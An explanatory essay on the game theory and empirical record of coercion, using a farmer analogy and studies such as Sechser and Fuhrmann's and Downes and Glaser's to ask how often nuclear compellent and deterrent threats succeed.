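In Schwarz and Sonin's model, a victim can sometimes do better by paying in instalments. The aggressor would forfeit future payments by attacking, so he has a reason to keep the peace each year. Medieval cities, for example, bought off stronger neighbours with annual contributions. Schwarz and Sonin show that this arrangement is always possible if both sides care only about average gains and losses. It can fail if payments strengthen the aggressor and each further loss hurts the victim more than the last. The victim may then prefer to fight early, while he still has the means.

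The exact figures are only a rough guide. In *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes*, Carlson and Dacey (2008) found that in models of deterrence, a challenger's decision whether to threaten can be remarkably sensitive to very small changes in the value of the status quo. The valley farmer's critical risk is similarly sensitive when the demand is small. If he values his farm at 98 instead of 100 with the extra field, and still at 96 without it, his critical risk drops by half, from about 0.004 to about 0.002.

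### When neither side knows the other's limit

The political scientist Robert Powell gave the idea of critical risk a firmer mathematical basis in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) by modelling crises in which states lack information about each other. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) presents a simpler version, in which a crisis becomes more likely to get out of control the longer it lasts and each state decides only when to quit. Powell defines a state's resolve as the maximum risk it would run to prevail, and he calculates it in the same way as critical risk.

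Powell shows that there is no crisis if both sides know whose resolve is higher. The less resolute side can't win however long it holds on, and holding on is dangerous, so it gives way at once. A valley farmer who knew he was in such a contest with a man willing to go to 80% would sign on the first day. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one.

Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which each side bids an amount of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides bear a risk equal to the lower bid, because the crisis ends when the lower bidder quits. If one side is ready to go to 20% and the other quits at 5%, both have run a 5% risk. Since even the loser bears this risk, it makes sense to bid well below one's limit. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then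 runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk for certain victory, but holding on a little longer only makes victory somewhat more likely.

In this model, a state that others believe to be resolute can hold out longer, and a state that believes its opponent to be resolute quits sooner. A moderately determined state with a reputation for resolve might therefore outlast a more determined one believed to be weak. Powell had already found in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) that the state with the greatest resolve may not prevail, and that greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail. So the more reckless state doesn't always win when neither side knows the other's limit, but a cautious defender can't count on such an exception if its opponent is known to be reckless.

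Powell treats a "rogue" state as one that is more determined to prevail than an ordinary state, and so more willing to take risks. As the United States comes to believe that a small nuclear state is more of a rogue, it becomes less likely to intervene, and the rogue becomes less likely to back down if the United States does intervene. The danger of a nuclear attack first rises and then falls, and is greatest when neither side can be confident of being the more determined. The danger is low against an obvious rogue only because the United States tends to give way.

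The theory also explains how a weaker party can refuse. A regime will usually run greater risks to stay in power than a foreign government will run to remove it, and both sides know this. Powell therefore expected the spread of nuclear weapons to protect small states from attempts to overthrow their regimes. The valley farmer could likewise hold out if the hill farmer demanded the entire farm and insisted that the family leave the country penniless. The valley farmer might then value conceding at −850 and refuse up to a risk of 950/1,000, or 0.95. The hill farmer, who would go from 10 to 110 if he won, would press on only up to a risk of 100/110, or about 0.91, so he would back down first.

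### Threats in small doses

The hill farmer with the dynamite could make only one enormous threat, which he would rather not carry out. Schwarz and Sonin show that a blackmailer who can make only this kind of threat gets nothing, because his victim knows that carrying it out would leave him worse off and that he therefore won't do it. This is true no matter how long the two of them go on dealing with each other.

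A blackmailer is much better off if he can create a small risk of disaster in view of the victim. Schwarz and Sonin illustrate this with the Chevalier d'Éon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who fell out with his ambassador. He had copies of secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade England, and demanded money and permission to stay. Publishing the letters could have made him despised as a traitor in both France and England, so the French court thought his demands ridiculous. D'Éon then published a pamphlet containing a few scraps of the correspondence and vague hints about the rest. Each hint might have led the English to look for the documents. The French gave him an allowance and let him stay.

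The hill farmer can do something similar with the sluice gate. Suppose that keeping it shut during a storm raises the water and creates a 0.5% chance that the dam bursts. He demands a payment of 4 and shuts the gate for one storm whenever the valley farmer refuses. The valley farmer would lose 1,000 in a flood, so each closure gives him an expected loss of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, and he would rather pay the 4. The hill farmer would lose only his strip, worth 10, so his expected loss is 0.005 × 10 = 0.05.

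Unlike with the dynamite, the blackmailer has a reason to shut the gate even after a refusal. In the equilibrium that Schwarz and Sonin describe, a victim who gets away with one refusal stops paying for good. The blackmailer shuts the gate to protect his future income, and 0.05 is small compared with that income. The victim knows this and pays, so the gate never has to close. Schwarz and Sonin prove that the blackmailer can extract nearly everything the victim would pay to avoid disaster, even though disaster would hurt them both. This mainly requires that the blackmailer prefer the gamble, with payments continuing if nothing goes wrong, to getting nothing from then on.

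But the same game has another equilibrium in which the victim never pays. If the hill farmer expects the valley farmer to refuse whatever happens at the sluice, he would lose 0.05 by shutting the gate and gain nothing, so he leaves it open. The theory doesn't determine which of the two outcomes will occur, because that depends on what the farmers expect of each other. Schwarz and Sonin also describe equilibria in which crises keep recurring. For instance, the aggressor might have to take a risk every five years because everyone would otherwise stop believing him.

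Convincing the hill farmer that he will refuse could be dangerous for the valley farmer, because the hill farmer loses little from each test and can repeat it many times. If the hill farmer shuts the gate through 20 storms, the chance that the dam bursts at least once is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. This is just under the 10% risk that the valley farmer would accept rather than lose everything. So the valley farmer should refuse from the start if he believes that paying would eventually lose him the farm and that the hill farmer will give up within 20 storms. If he thinks the hill farmer could keep going for 50 storms, the risk rises to about 22%, and on these figures he should pay.

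### Refusing without matching

The valley farmer can safely ignore the dynamite if the hill farmer values his strip and has not bound himself to act, and if the remaining chance of spite or madness is below the valley farmer's critical risk. Ignoring it is a reasonable bet when the hill farmer demands two-fifths of the farm, but it is harder to justify over a single field unless the valley farmer has good reason to expect more demands. At the sluice, he also needs the hill farmer to give up fairly soon.

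He can improve his position by protecting himself, though partial protection may do little. A flood wall that prevented half the damage would cut his possible loss from 1,000 to 500 and raise his critical risk from 0.04 to 0.08. The wall would have to prevent 95% of the damage to raise his critical risk to the hill farmer's 0.80. Powell likewise found that missile defences would make little difference to either side's behaviour unless they were very good. The American system was reportedly required to be 95% effective against a small attack, but William Perry, a former defence secretary, expected 80–90% on the test range and much less in use.

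Powell also found that a moderately good defence can make a nuclear strike more likely, because the protected state pushes harder in a crisis and it becomes less clear which side is more determined. A lock on the sluice gate would help differently from a wall, by taking away the hill farmer's means of creating the risk.

The valley farmer could match the threat by jamming a second gate until the hill farmer withdrew his demand. Suppose that refusing already carries a 2% chance of a flood, which is within the valley farmer's 4% limit, and that the second gate adds an independent 3%. The total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%, which exceeds his limit but is far below the hill farmer's limit of 80%. To frighten the hill farmer into quitting, he would have to create about 20 times as much risk as he can accept himself. Matching works best against opponents who are more careful than the defender,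 whom he has least need to frighten.

Jamming the gate could still help when the hill farmer doesn't know the valley farmer's limit. In Powell's model, a state does better if others believe it is resolute, and a man who jams a gate may look more resolute than he is. But he would be running a real risk of drowning his family to create that impression, and the hill farmer might wait to see whether he kept it up.

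The valley farmer can get some of the same benefit by making it hard for himself to concede. The trust that forbids him to sell does this without adding any water to the dam. Slantchev describes a similar arrangement in which a president lets a more hawkish Congress make the final decision on agreements, and can then truthfully tell the other side that Congress would never accept their terms. He warns that a leader used to dictatorship may not believe that anyone can bind a president this way. The trust therefore works only if the hill farmer learns of it, believes it is binding and can still turn back.

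## How often have nuclear-armed states got what they demanded?

Nuclear weapons are the closest real equivalent to the hill farmer's dynamite. Between 1945 and 2001, nuclear-armed states made about fifty demands of other states, backed by threats of force. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) found that these states got their way no more often than states with only conventional forces. This suggests that the power to cause a catastrophe is not enough to win concessions. Other political scientists, using different data, have found that nuclear weapons do help.

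### What counts as a threat

The figures in *Standoffs* come from a dataset that Sechser (2011) introduced in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. He collected 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another state change the status quo and threatened to use force if it did not. Some episodes had several challengers, so the dataset has 242 pairs of challenger and target.

Sechser included only demands for a material change. In 1950, for example, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned American forces to stay out of North Korea. Sechser left this warning out because Washington had approved an advance over the border but no American troops had yet crossed it. The challenger also had to threaten force, in words or through conspicuous military manoeuvres, and the two sides could not already be at war. Sechser thought wartime threats were probably different in kind, because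 Schelling's argument about the last clear chance concerns who starts the fighting.

Sechser counted threats even if they set no deadline. Schelling thought a compellent demand needed one, but Sechser found that challengers rarely set one explicitly, since leaders like to keep their options open. Sechser also counted threats that may have been bluffs, because the target could not have known at the time whether they were.

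A threat succeeds in this dataset only if the target complies voluntarily. The American-led coalition had to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991 because Iraq had rejected its ultimatum, so Sechser counted the threat as a failure. Iran released its American embassy hostages in 1981, but the threat of force had faded by then, so he counted that threat as a failure too. Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41%. In their book, Sechser and Fuhrmann also require that the challenger used no force at all, and a little over 30% of threats met that stricter standard.

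### The results

By the stricter standard, challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other challengers. Challengers with nuclear weapons facing targets without them succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 33% in all other cases.

Nuclear and non-nuclear states may differ in other ways that affect whether their threats work. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore estimated the probability of success while holding constant factors such as the balance of conventional forces, the two states' history of conflict, the importance of the issue and whether the challenger had mobilised troops. The estimate was 29% for a nuclear challenger and 41% for a non-nuclear one. This difference was not statistically significant, meaning that a gap that large could easily have arisen by chance even if nuclear weapons had no effect.

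The figures give no sign that having nuclear weapons makes a demand more likely to succeed, but they don't establish that it makes success less likely. The nuclear states' success rate is based on only fifty cases, and six more successes would have raised it from 20% to 32% and closed the gap.

Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no advantage for nuclear states when they counted warheads, compared the two sides' totals as a ratio and as a difference, or dropped cases before 1945. The result also held when they counted a threat as successful even if the challenger had used limited force, with fewer than 100 deaths on the target's side, or the target had met only some of the demands.

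The ten nuclear successes come from seven crises. When the Bosnian Serbs withdrew their heavy artillery from around Sarajevo in 1994, for example, it counted as three successes because the United States, Britain and France had threatened them together. The challenger gave any hint of a nuclear attack in only two of the seven crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962.

### Why the bomb might add so little

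Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things. A state whose army could seize a disputed province has a good chance of getting it by threat, since the owner may prefer to give it up without a fight. A nuclear attack, however, might destroy the province. It also wouldn't help much with other common demands. In 2001 the United States wanted Afghanistan to hand over Osama bin Laden, and bombing a poor, rural country with nuclear weapons would not have found him.

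A challenger could threaten instead to punish the target by destroying its capital. But it would then face sanctions and isolation, and other states would have reason to ally against it or build their own nuclear weapons. Britain and France faced international uproar in 1956 merely for attacking Egypt with conventional forces.

A government might accept such consequences to save itself. Sechser and Fuhrmann list 41 failed threats by nuclear states, but neither the challenger's survival nor its government's was at stake in any of them. South Africa, for example, wanted its neighbours to stop helping anti-apartheid rebels, and Britain wanted Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands. These challengers were in a similar position to the hill farmer after a final refusal.

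Schelling proposed getting round this problem by creating a risk of disaster instead of promising one. If nuclear states did this regularly, we would expect them to act more aggressively in crises than other states. But nuclear challengers mobilised or displayed their forces in about 78% of cases, only slightly more than the 74% for other challengers. Among the 41 failures, Sechser and Fuhrmann found significant nuclear brinkmanship only in the Soviet dispute with China in 1969 and the Indian dispute with Pakistan in 2001–02.

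Their data are therefore a fairly good test of whether owning a terrible weapon wins concessions, but a much poorer test of what a reckless challenger could achieve, because almost all the challengers were careful with their nuclear weapons. Some evidence suggests that visible risk-taking matters. In Sechser's article, which used the looser standard of success, threats accompanied by a show of force worked 50% of the time and those without one only 12.5%. But a government that mobilises may also care more about the issue, so the display itself may not explain the whole difference.

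### The opposite finding

Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal reached a different conclusion in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009). They studied 79 pairs of opponents in 36 crises involving at least one nuclear-armed state. As Downes and Glaser report in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, they found that a state was more likely to prevail if it had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not. The advantage shrank or disappeared when both had nuclear weapons.

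Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) looks only at crises between nuclear powers. Among 52 pairs of opposing states from 20 crises, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after Kroenig allowed for conventional strength and for how states get into such crises. He explains this through brinkmanship. A state that expects to suffer less than its opponent in a nuclear war has a higher critical risk, meaning it will accept a greater chance of war before backing down, so superiority gives it more resolve. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimates that superior states are over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

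Kroenig's article and an earlier version of Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument both appeared in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization*. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev credit the two articles with reviving the debate about whether larger arsenals give states more resolve.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counted. Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, took his cases from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which was compiled to study crises in general. Many crises involve no demand that anyone give something up. Even with a generous definition of a match, Sechser could match only 117 of the dataset's 435 crises between 1918 and 2001 (27%) with a threat in his own collection.

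Sechser and Fuhrmann give the example of the Congo in 1964, where Belgian paratroopers flew in on American aircraft to rescue hostages from rebels. The Soviet Union denounced the operation. Kroenig's analysis counts this as a American victory over the Soviet Union because the crisis dataset codes it that way, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviets and they had conceded nothing. Studies using crisis data also tend to treat the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, since they don't separate winning by threat from winning by force.

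A state can also win a crisis by keeping what it already has. If nuclear weapons help defenders but not challengers, nuclear states could win more crises without their demands becoming any more effective, and both findings might be right. The two studies also look at different opponents. In a critique of Sechser and Fuhrmann on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig framed the question as who achieves their goals in high-stakes nuclear crises, whereas most of the nuclear challengers in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study were threatening states without nuclear weapons.

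The data on demands are more relevant to a defender who wants to know whether a dangerous opponent can take what he has. But they are also limited, because they include only threats that someone actually made.

### The threats nobody had to make

In Sechser's data, higher military spending, like nuclear weapons, goes with failure. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets did succeeded in 36% of episodes, compared with 60% for those that spent the same or less. A larger army is unlikely to make threats less frightening. Strong and weak states probably make threats in different circumstances, which would produce a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases we observe are not a random sample of all cases.

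Suppose a nuclear state and a non-nuclear state each want something from 100 neighbours. Fifty of the nuclear state's neighbours fear it so much that they agree when asked, without being threatened. It threatens the other 50, who are the stubborn ones, and 10 give in. Only 10 of the non-nuclear state's neighbours agree when asked. It threatens the remaining 90, and 30 give in.

A researcher who counted only the threats would find that the nuclear state succeeded with 10 of 50, or 20%, and the non-nuclear state with 30 of 90, or 33%. Sechser and Fuhrmann found almost exactly these rates. Yet the nuclear state got what it wanted from 60 of its neighbours, and the non-nuclear state from only 40.

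The observed success rate can also overstate how well a typical threat would work, because states may not make threats when they expect a refusal.

Sechser and Fuhrmann were mainly concerned that nuclear states might choose harder disputes. They checked for this in three ways, first by comparing what was at stake. Only 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues states generally care about most, compared with 72% of other states' demands. Several of the demands that failed seemed to require little of the target. North Korea could have released the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American ship it captured in 1968, without harming its own security, and Cambodia could have done the same with the *Mayaguez* in 1975.

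This check is reliable only if it measures stakes well. Releasing a ship may do a government no military harm and still humiliate it, particularly when the release is public and on a superpower's orders. Schelling had described the same difficulty with Quemoy, an island of little value that the Americans felt unable to abandon under pressure.

The two researchers next compared nuclear with non-nuclear challengers in high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately. Nuclear states had no consistent advantage in either.

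Finally, they used a statistical model that jointly estimates how likely a state is to make a threat and how likely the threat is to succeed. This check comes closest to accounting for cases like the imaginary neighbours who agreed at once. The results hardly changed, and nuclear states were no more likely than others to make compellent threats. This makes a large hidden advantage for nuclear states less plausible but can't rule one out, because the model corrects only for what researchers can measure, and a government that quietly gives way to avoid a threat has good reason not to publicise it.

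Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin explain the pattern in the crisis data as a selection effect. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023) found that having more nuclear weapons was associated with victory when the two arsenals were similar in size, but gave no advantage when one was much larger. A heavily outgunned state will usually give way before a crisis starts, unless giving way would also threaten its existence. The weak states that appear in lopsided crises are therefore mostly those prepared to run very large risks, like the valley farmer when the hill farmer demanded his entire farm and his family's exile. Their success in holding out is poor evidence that a weak defender with less at stake could do the same, since such a defender might have given way before a crisis began.

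### Ten nuclear threats

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, an article in *Security Studies*, Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser (2026) start from the observation that most cases cited on both sides of the debate over whether nuclear threats work are irrelevant, because nobody in them made a nuclear threat. They define a nuclear compellent threat as a demand that the target change the status quo, backed by an explicit or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon if it refuses.

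In an earlier working paper, Downes and Glaser applied this definition to the existing datasets. Of the 50 compellent threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, only six, or 12%, involved a nuclear threat. The share was 17% in Kroenig's data and 6% in Beardsley and Asal's. Sechser and Fuhrmann could reply that they were testing the common belief that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner leverage in every dispute, whether or not anyone mentions it, rather than nuclear threats specifically, so the non-nuclear threats belong in the sample.

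In the working paper, Downes and Glaser identify ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and consider three of them plausible successes. The abstract of the published article has the same argument but no totals, so these counts come from the working paper.

| Year | Threatener and target | Demand | Route | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes |
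| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Withdraw from Suez | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Selection | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Selection | Yes |
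| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Drop request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists | Selection | No |

Downes and Glaser left out nuclear threats meant to deter, such as North Korea's in 2013, and demands backed only by conventional force. They also left out the Korean War in 1953. President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles later said that nuclear threats had made China agree to end the war, but none of the ways they supposedly delivered these threats holds up under examination.

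In the "selection" route in the table, a crisis builds up in steps. At each step, both governments consider what they know of each other's weapons and interests, and a government with little at stake drops out. By the time one makes a nuclear threat, the other has already passed up several chances to give in. The two are then likely to be well matched, since any great advantage in weapons or determination would probably have ended the crisis sooner. The outcome depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis, so comparing their arsenals beforehand won't show who will win.

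On the "surprise" route, the target enters the crisis without expecting a nuclear threat, so it has no chance to avoid one and must suddenly take the nuclear balance into account. Downes and Glaser therefore expect a large nuclear advantage to help the threatener, though it may not if the threatener plainly cares little about the issue.

The Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin made such a threat in November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt to reverse its takeover of the Suez Canal. He wrote to both governments, asking the British how they would fare if stronger states attacked them with "rocket weapons". The Soviets could not yet strike either country this way and had much less at stake than their targets. Britain and France halted the operation, but scholars almost unanimously attribute this to American economic pressure. Sechser's dataset nevertheless counts the threat as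 a success against each country. Reclassifying both cases as failures would lower the nuclear states' success rate from 20% to about 16%.

### The three successes

The clearest example of the selection route began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese forces ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an island in the river between the two countries, and killed about thirty soldiers. The Soviets wanted China to resume border talks. In June they sent bombers to the Far East, where the crews practised attacking mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. The Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, still refused to talk. He believed that the Soviets cared little about the border.

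In August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. CIA director Richard Helms told reporters about these inquiries on 27 August. China's leaders ordered preparations to evacuate the big cities, and workers started digging air-raid shelters. On 7 October China agreed to talks and dropped its demand that the Soviets first acknowledge that the border rested on "unequal" treaties.

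The Soviets had overwhelming nuclear superiority in both June and August, but by Downes and Glaser's account, Mao changed his view of whether they would use their nuclear weapons. The Soviets also demanded little, only that China hold talks, so China's critical risk was probably low.

Elsewhere in their book, Sechser and Fuhrmann consider the same crisis a feeble success at best, because China conceded nothing in the talks. Downes and Glaser reply that the Soviets had demanded only talks and made no further nuclear threats once they got them. Hyun-Binn Cho argues that China may have agreed to talks for a different reason. It had heard that President Nixon wanted better relations with China, and Chinese analysts thought that talking to Moscow would help bring them about.

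Japan's surrender in 1945 is the clearest case of surprise, because the Japanese government did not know that the atomic bomb existed. After the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August, President Truman threatened more such attacks if Japan did not surrender. The Americans bombed Nagasaki three days later, on the same day that the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. Historians still disagree about whether the bombings or the invasion mattered more to Emperor Hirohito, whose intervention broke the deadlock in his cabinet. Few later targets have been in Japan's position, already losing a war and without nuclear weapons to strike back with.

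In Cuba, the third success, Kennedy also made concessions, and news that American forces had gone to their second-highest level of alert reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. Each of the three successes therefore has another plausible explanation or involved a bargain, and under a strict standard none might count as a victory for nuclear threats alone. Even if all three count, nuclear threats have about the same success rate as the demands of non-nuclear states.

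### How far ten cases can go

Three successes in ten is a 30% rate, but a sample this small is compatible with very different underlying rates. If nuclear threats worked only one time in ten, ten independent attempts would produce three or more successes about 7% of the time. If they worked six times in ten, ten attempts would produce three or fewer successes about 5% of the time. The ten cases are good evidence against the view that nuclear threats nearly always work, but they are too few to show whether such threats work rarely or about half the time.

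The cases are not independent. The Soviet Union made five of the ten threats, Khrushchev repeated much the same demand over Berlin, and the two threats against China belonged to one crisis. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, object to treating nuclear crises as interchangeable, because so much depended on the particular leaders, their mistakes and luck. They are criticizing people who cite past crises as proof that larger arsenals bring leverage, but the objection applies equally to anyone who cites a low success rate as proof that nuclear threats fail. It matters less for the modest conclusion that owning nuclear weapons does not reliably get a state what it demands, since a few clear failures are enough to support that.

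States that make nuclear threats in the future may also have more at stake than those that made them in the past. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear coercion could work for a state with vital interests and weak conventional forces, but they expect such cases to be extremely rare. Downes and Glaser agree that they have been rare but are less sure that they will remain so. They imagine China invading Taiwan and losing to an American intervention. China might then threaten to use nuclear weapons unless the United States withdrew. Although China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, its interest in the island could make the threat believable.

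A defender also needs to know what happens after a threat fails, which a success rate doesn't show. None of the seven failed threats in the table led to a nuclear attack, which supports the argument that threateners usually have little to gain by following through. But even if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of an attack, there would have been about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of no attack in all seven cases. The valley farmer, whose limit was 4%, would need to see about 74 refusals in a row without an attack before he could be 95% confident that the risk was below that limit.

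Some of the seven were not refusals. Britain and France left Suez for reasons other than the Soviet threat, and the Soviets could not tell what Nixon wanted them to do when he ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969. The Western powers clearly did refuse to leave Berlin, and Khrushchev extended his deadlines and eventually dropped them. But the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, so the Berlin crises are poor evidence of how a defender would fare if it refused an opponent who had less to fear from a war.

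## Does deterrence succeed more often when the two are compared directly?

To show that compelling is harder than deterring, researchers must compare success rates for both, not just find a low rate for demands. If nuclear-armed states get what they demand a fifth of the time, but their warnings against attack also work only a fifth of the time, a defender has no asymmetry to rely on. The comparison is difficult because successful deterrence often produces no event to count.

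### Counting attacks that didn't happen

Huth and Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), tried to get round this by studying only crises in which one state had openly threatened to attack another and a defender had openly threatened the attacker in return. They collected 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 of *extended deterrence*, in which a state tries to protect another country rather than itself. They excluded North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, for example, because they judged that the United States had given no overt warning beforehand.

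Huth and Russett counted deterrence as a failure if the attacker went ahead or the defender made substantial concessions under the threat of force, as Fearon explains in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002). By this definition, the Munich crisis of 1938 was a failure because Hitler got part of Czechoslovakia, even though there was no war. In a later version of the dataset, deterrence succeeded in 34 of 58 cases, or 59%. In 2002, Vesna Danilovic reported a rate of 50%, using different data on great powers. Sechser compared both figures with the 41% of compellent threats in his own dataset that won full compliance, and tentatively concluded that compellent threats are less likely to work than deterrent ones.

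A gap as wide as the one between 59% and 41% would arise by chance only about one time in fifty if both collections were random samples, which they are not. The gap also depends on a fairly small number of judgements. If ten of the 34 successes were really failures, the rate for deterrence would fall to 24 of 58, which is also 41%.

The two rates also measure different things. Sechser counts a demand as successful only if the target complies fully. Huth and Russett count deterrence as successful if the attacker does nothing, so their successes may include bluffers who never meant to attack. Sechser thought this error was less likely with demands, since few governments would demand something the target already intended to give up. But deterring an attack on another country is probably harder than deterring an attack on one's own, because the attacker may doubt that anyone will fight over somebody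 else's territory. Figures for extended deterrence may therefore understate how well a state can deter attacks on itself.

A single crisis can contain both kinds of threat. Suppose that in 100 crises a challenger demands some territory and a defender threatens to fight for it. The challenger backs down in 45, gets the territory in 30 and attacks in 25. Deterrence succeeded in 45% of the crises and compellence in 30%, and both failed in the 25% that ended in an attack. This comparison would be fairer than one between separate datasets because both threats concern the same territory, but the result would still depend on which side was stronger.

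Nuclear weapons don't clearly help deterrers either. Huth and Russett found that neither owning them nor having a formal alliance made a systematic difference to whether deterrence succeeded. Success was more likely when the defender had close economic and political ties with the country it was protecting and a local military advantage. Signorino and Tarar's (2006) re-analysis contradicted many of these findings, so what makes deterrence work is less settled than the basic count.

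Huth and Russett also cite a study by A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler in which nuclear powers prevailed in about half of their deterrence crises. That is well above the 20% success rate of demands made by nuclear-armed states. But Huth and Russett warn that earlier studies of this kind made questionable choices about which cases to include and how to measure them.

### A recount

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed most of Huth and Russett's cases and accepted only ten as genuine attempts at deterrence, of which they judged that at most two succeeded. They rejected most of the others because they saw too little evidence that the attacker seriously intended to attack or that the defender seriously intended to defend. For example, they thought that Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and that the Iraqi premier Qasim was probably bluffing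 when he threatened Kuwait in 1961.

Fearon points out that they regarded only one success as robust, an American warning to Turkey in 1964 not to invade Cyprus. Even in that case, the United States threatened to suspend economic aid, not to fight.

Huth and Russett had relied on visible behaviour, such as public statements and troop movements. They replied that judging true intentions from documents required rules that a researcher could apply without knowing how the crisis ended, and that Lebow and Stein had not supplied any. Fearon adds that an attacker with no plans for war may still hope for concessions. If Iraq had expected Kuwait to make concessions out of fear, a warning that prevented this did some good, even if Iraqi troops would never have crossed the border.

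| Count | Kind of threat | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser | Compellence | 87 of 210 (41%) |
| Huth and Russett, later dataset | Extended deterrence in a crisis | 34 of 58 (59%) |
| Danilovic | Extended deterrence among great powers | 50% |
| Lebow and Stein | Extended deterrence, cases they accepted | At most 2 of 10 (20%) |

Depending on whose reading one prefers, then, deterrence in a crisis works either noticeably more often than compellence or only half as often.

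Walter Petersen avoided some of these difficulties by studying both kinds of threat together. In 1986 he examined 135 conflicts and concluded that deterring an immediate threat was usually no easier than compelling. Sechser, however, cites the same work as finding that deterrent threats are more likely to succeed, so it isn't safe to rely heavily on it for either view.

Sechser also found faults in Petersen's 58 episodes of compellence. Petersen assumed that every war between states began with a failed compellent threat. He included the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, although Egypt and Syria had made no demand before it. Counting such wars as failures makes compellence look harder than it is. If Petersen found little difference between the two kinds of threat despite this error, correcting it would strengthen the case against Schelling.

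Petersen's other error was to treat the Soviet Union as a compeller in Cuba, though it had demanded nothing and hoped to finish its missile sites before the Americans noticed. Some sudden moves of this kind work and others don't, so counting them as compellence might raise or lower its apparent success rate.

### General and immediate deterrence

These studies cover deterrence only after somebody has made a threat. In 1977 the political scientist Patrick Morgan called this *immediate deterrence*, to distinguish it from *general deterrence*, which keeps an opponent from making a challenge at all. General deterrence works when a burglar reads an alarm sign and walks past. A householder who shouts that the police are coming once the burglar has a crowbar in the window frame is attempting immediate deterrence.

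Suppose a landowner has 100 neighbours. Ninety never threaten his land and ten do. When he warns the ten that he will fight, four back down. A researcher who studies only these ten crises will report a success rate of 40%, about the same as for compellence. But if 30 of the quiet neighbours wanted the land and fear stopped them from trying to take it, deterrence worked on 34 of the 40 who wanted it, or 85%. If fear stopped only two, and no other quiet neighbour wanted the land, deterrence worked on 6 of 12, or 50%. Nobody can observe how many of the quiet neighbours were deterred, so the true success rate is unknown.

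Petersen and Schelling could therefore both be right. Deterrence might be easy in general but difficult in a crisis, because the challengers who are easily frightened have already stayed away. Once a crisis begins, the challenger's leaders may also suffer at home if they don't carry out a threat, so an opponent facing immediate deterrence can no longer give way unnoticed.

Fearon carries this selection effect further and argues that the most believable warnings should fail most often in the crises we observe. Suppose two countries each have something that 100 other governments want. Everyone expects the first country's protector to fight, so only five very determined governments threaten it, and the protector's warning stops one of them. Everyone expects the second country's protector to stay out, so 40 governments threaten it, and the protector's unexpected warning stops 30. The first protector's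 warnings work 20% of the time and the second's 75%, even though the first country suffers four attacks and the second suffers ten.

German behaviour in two crises illustrates the argument. One was the Venezuelan dispute of 1903, when Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts after inquiries in Washington suggested that the Americans were very unlikely to resist. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Germany accepted arbitration, although it had no strong reason to think Roosevelt would go to war over Venezuela.

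In July 1914, by contrast, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought there was at least an even chance that Russia would fight if Austria attacked Serbia, and he backed Austria anyway. When Russia began to mobilise, he believed it intended to fight, but he had already accepted that risk. He had thought British intervention less likely. After a fairly clear British warning on 29 July, he twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint, but it was too late.

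Fearon thinks this explains why Lebow and Stein found so few successes. They discarded the bluffers and the opportunists, which left the crises in which both sides were most determined. His theory predicts their result, but the result doesn't prove the theory, since they would also have found few successes if deterrent threats didn't work very well.

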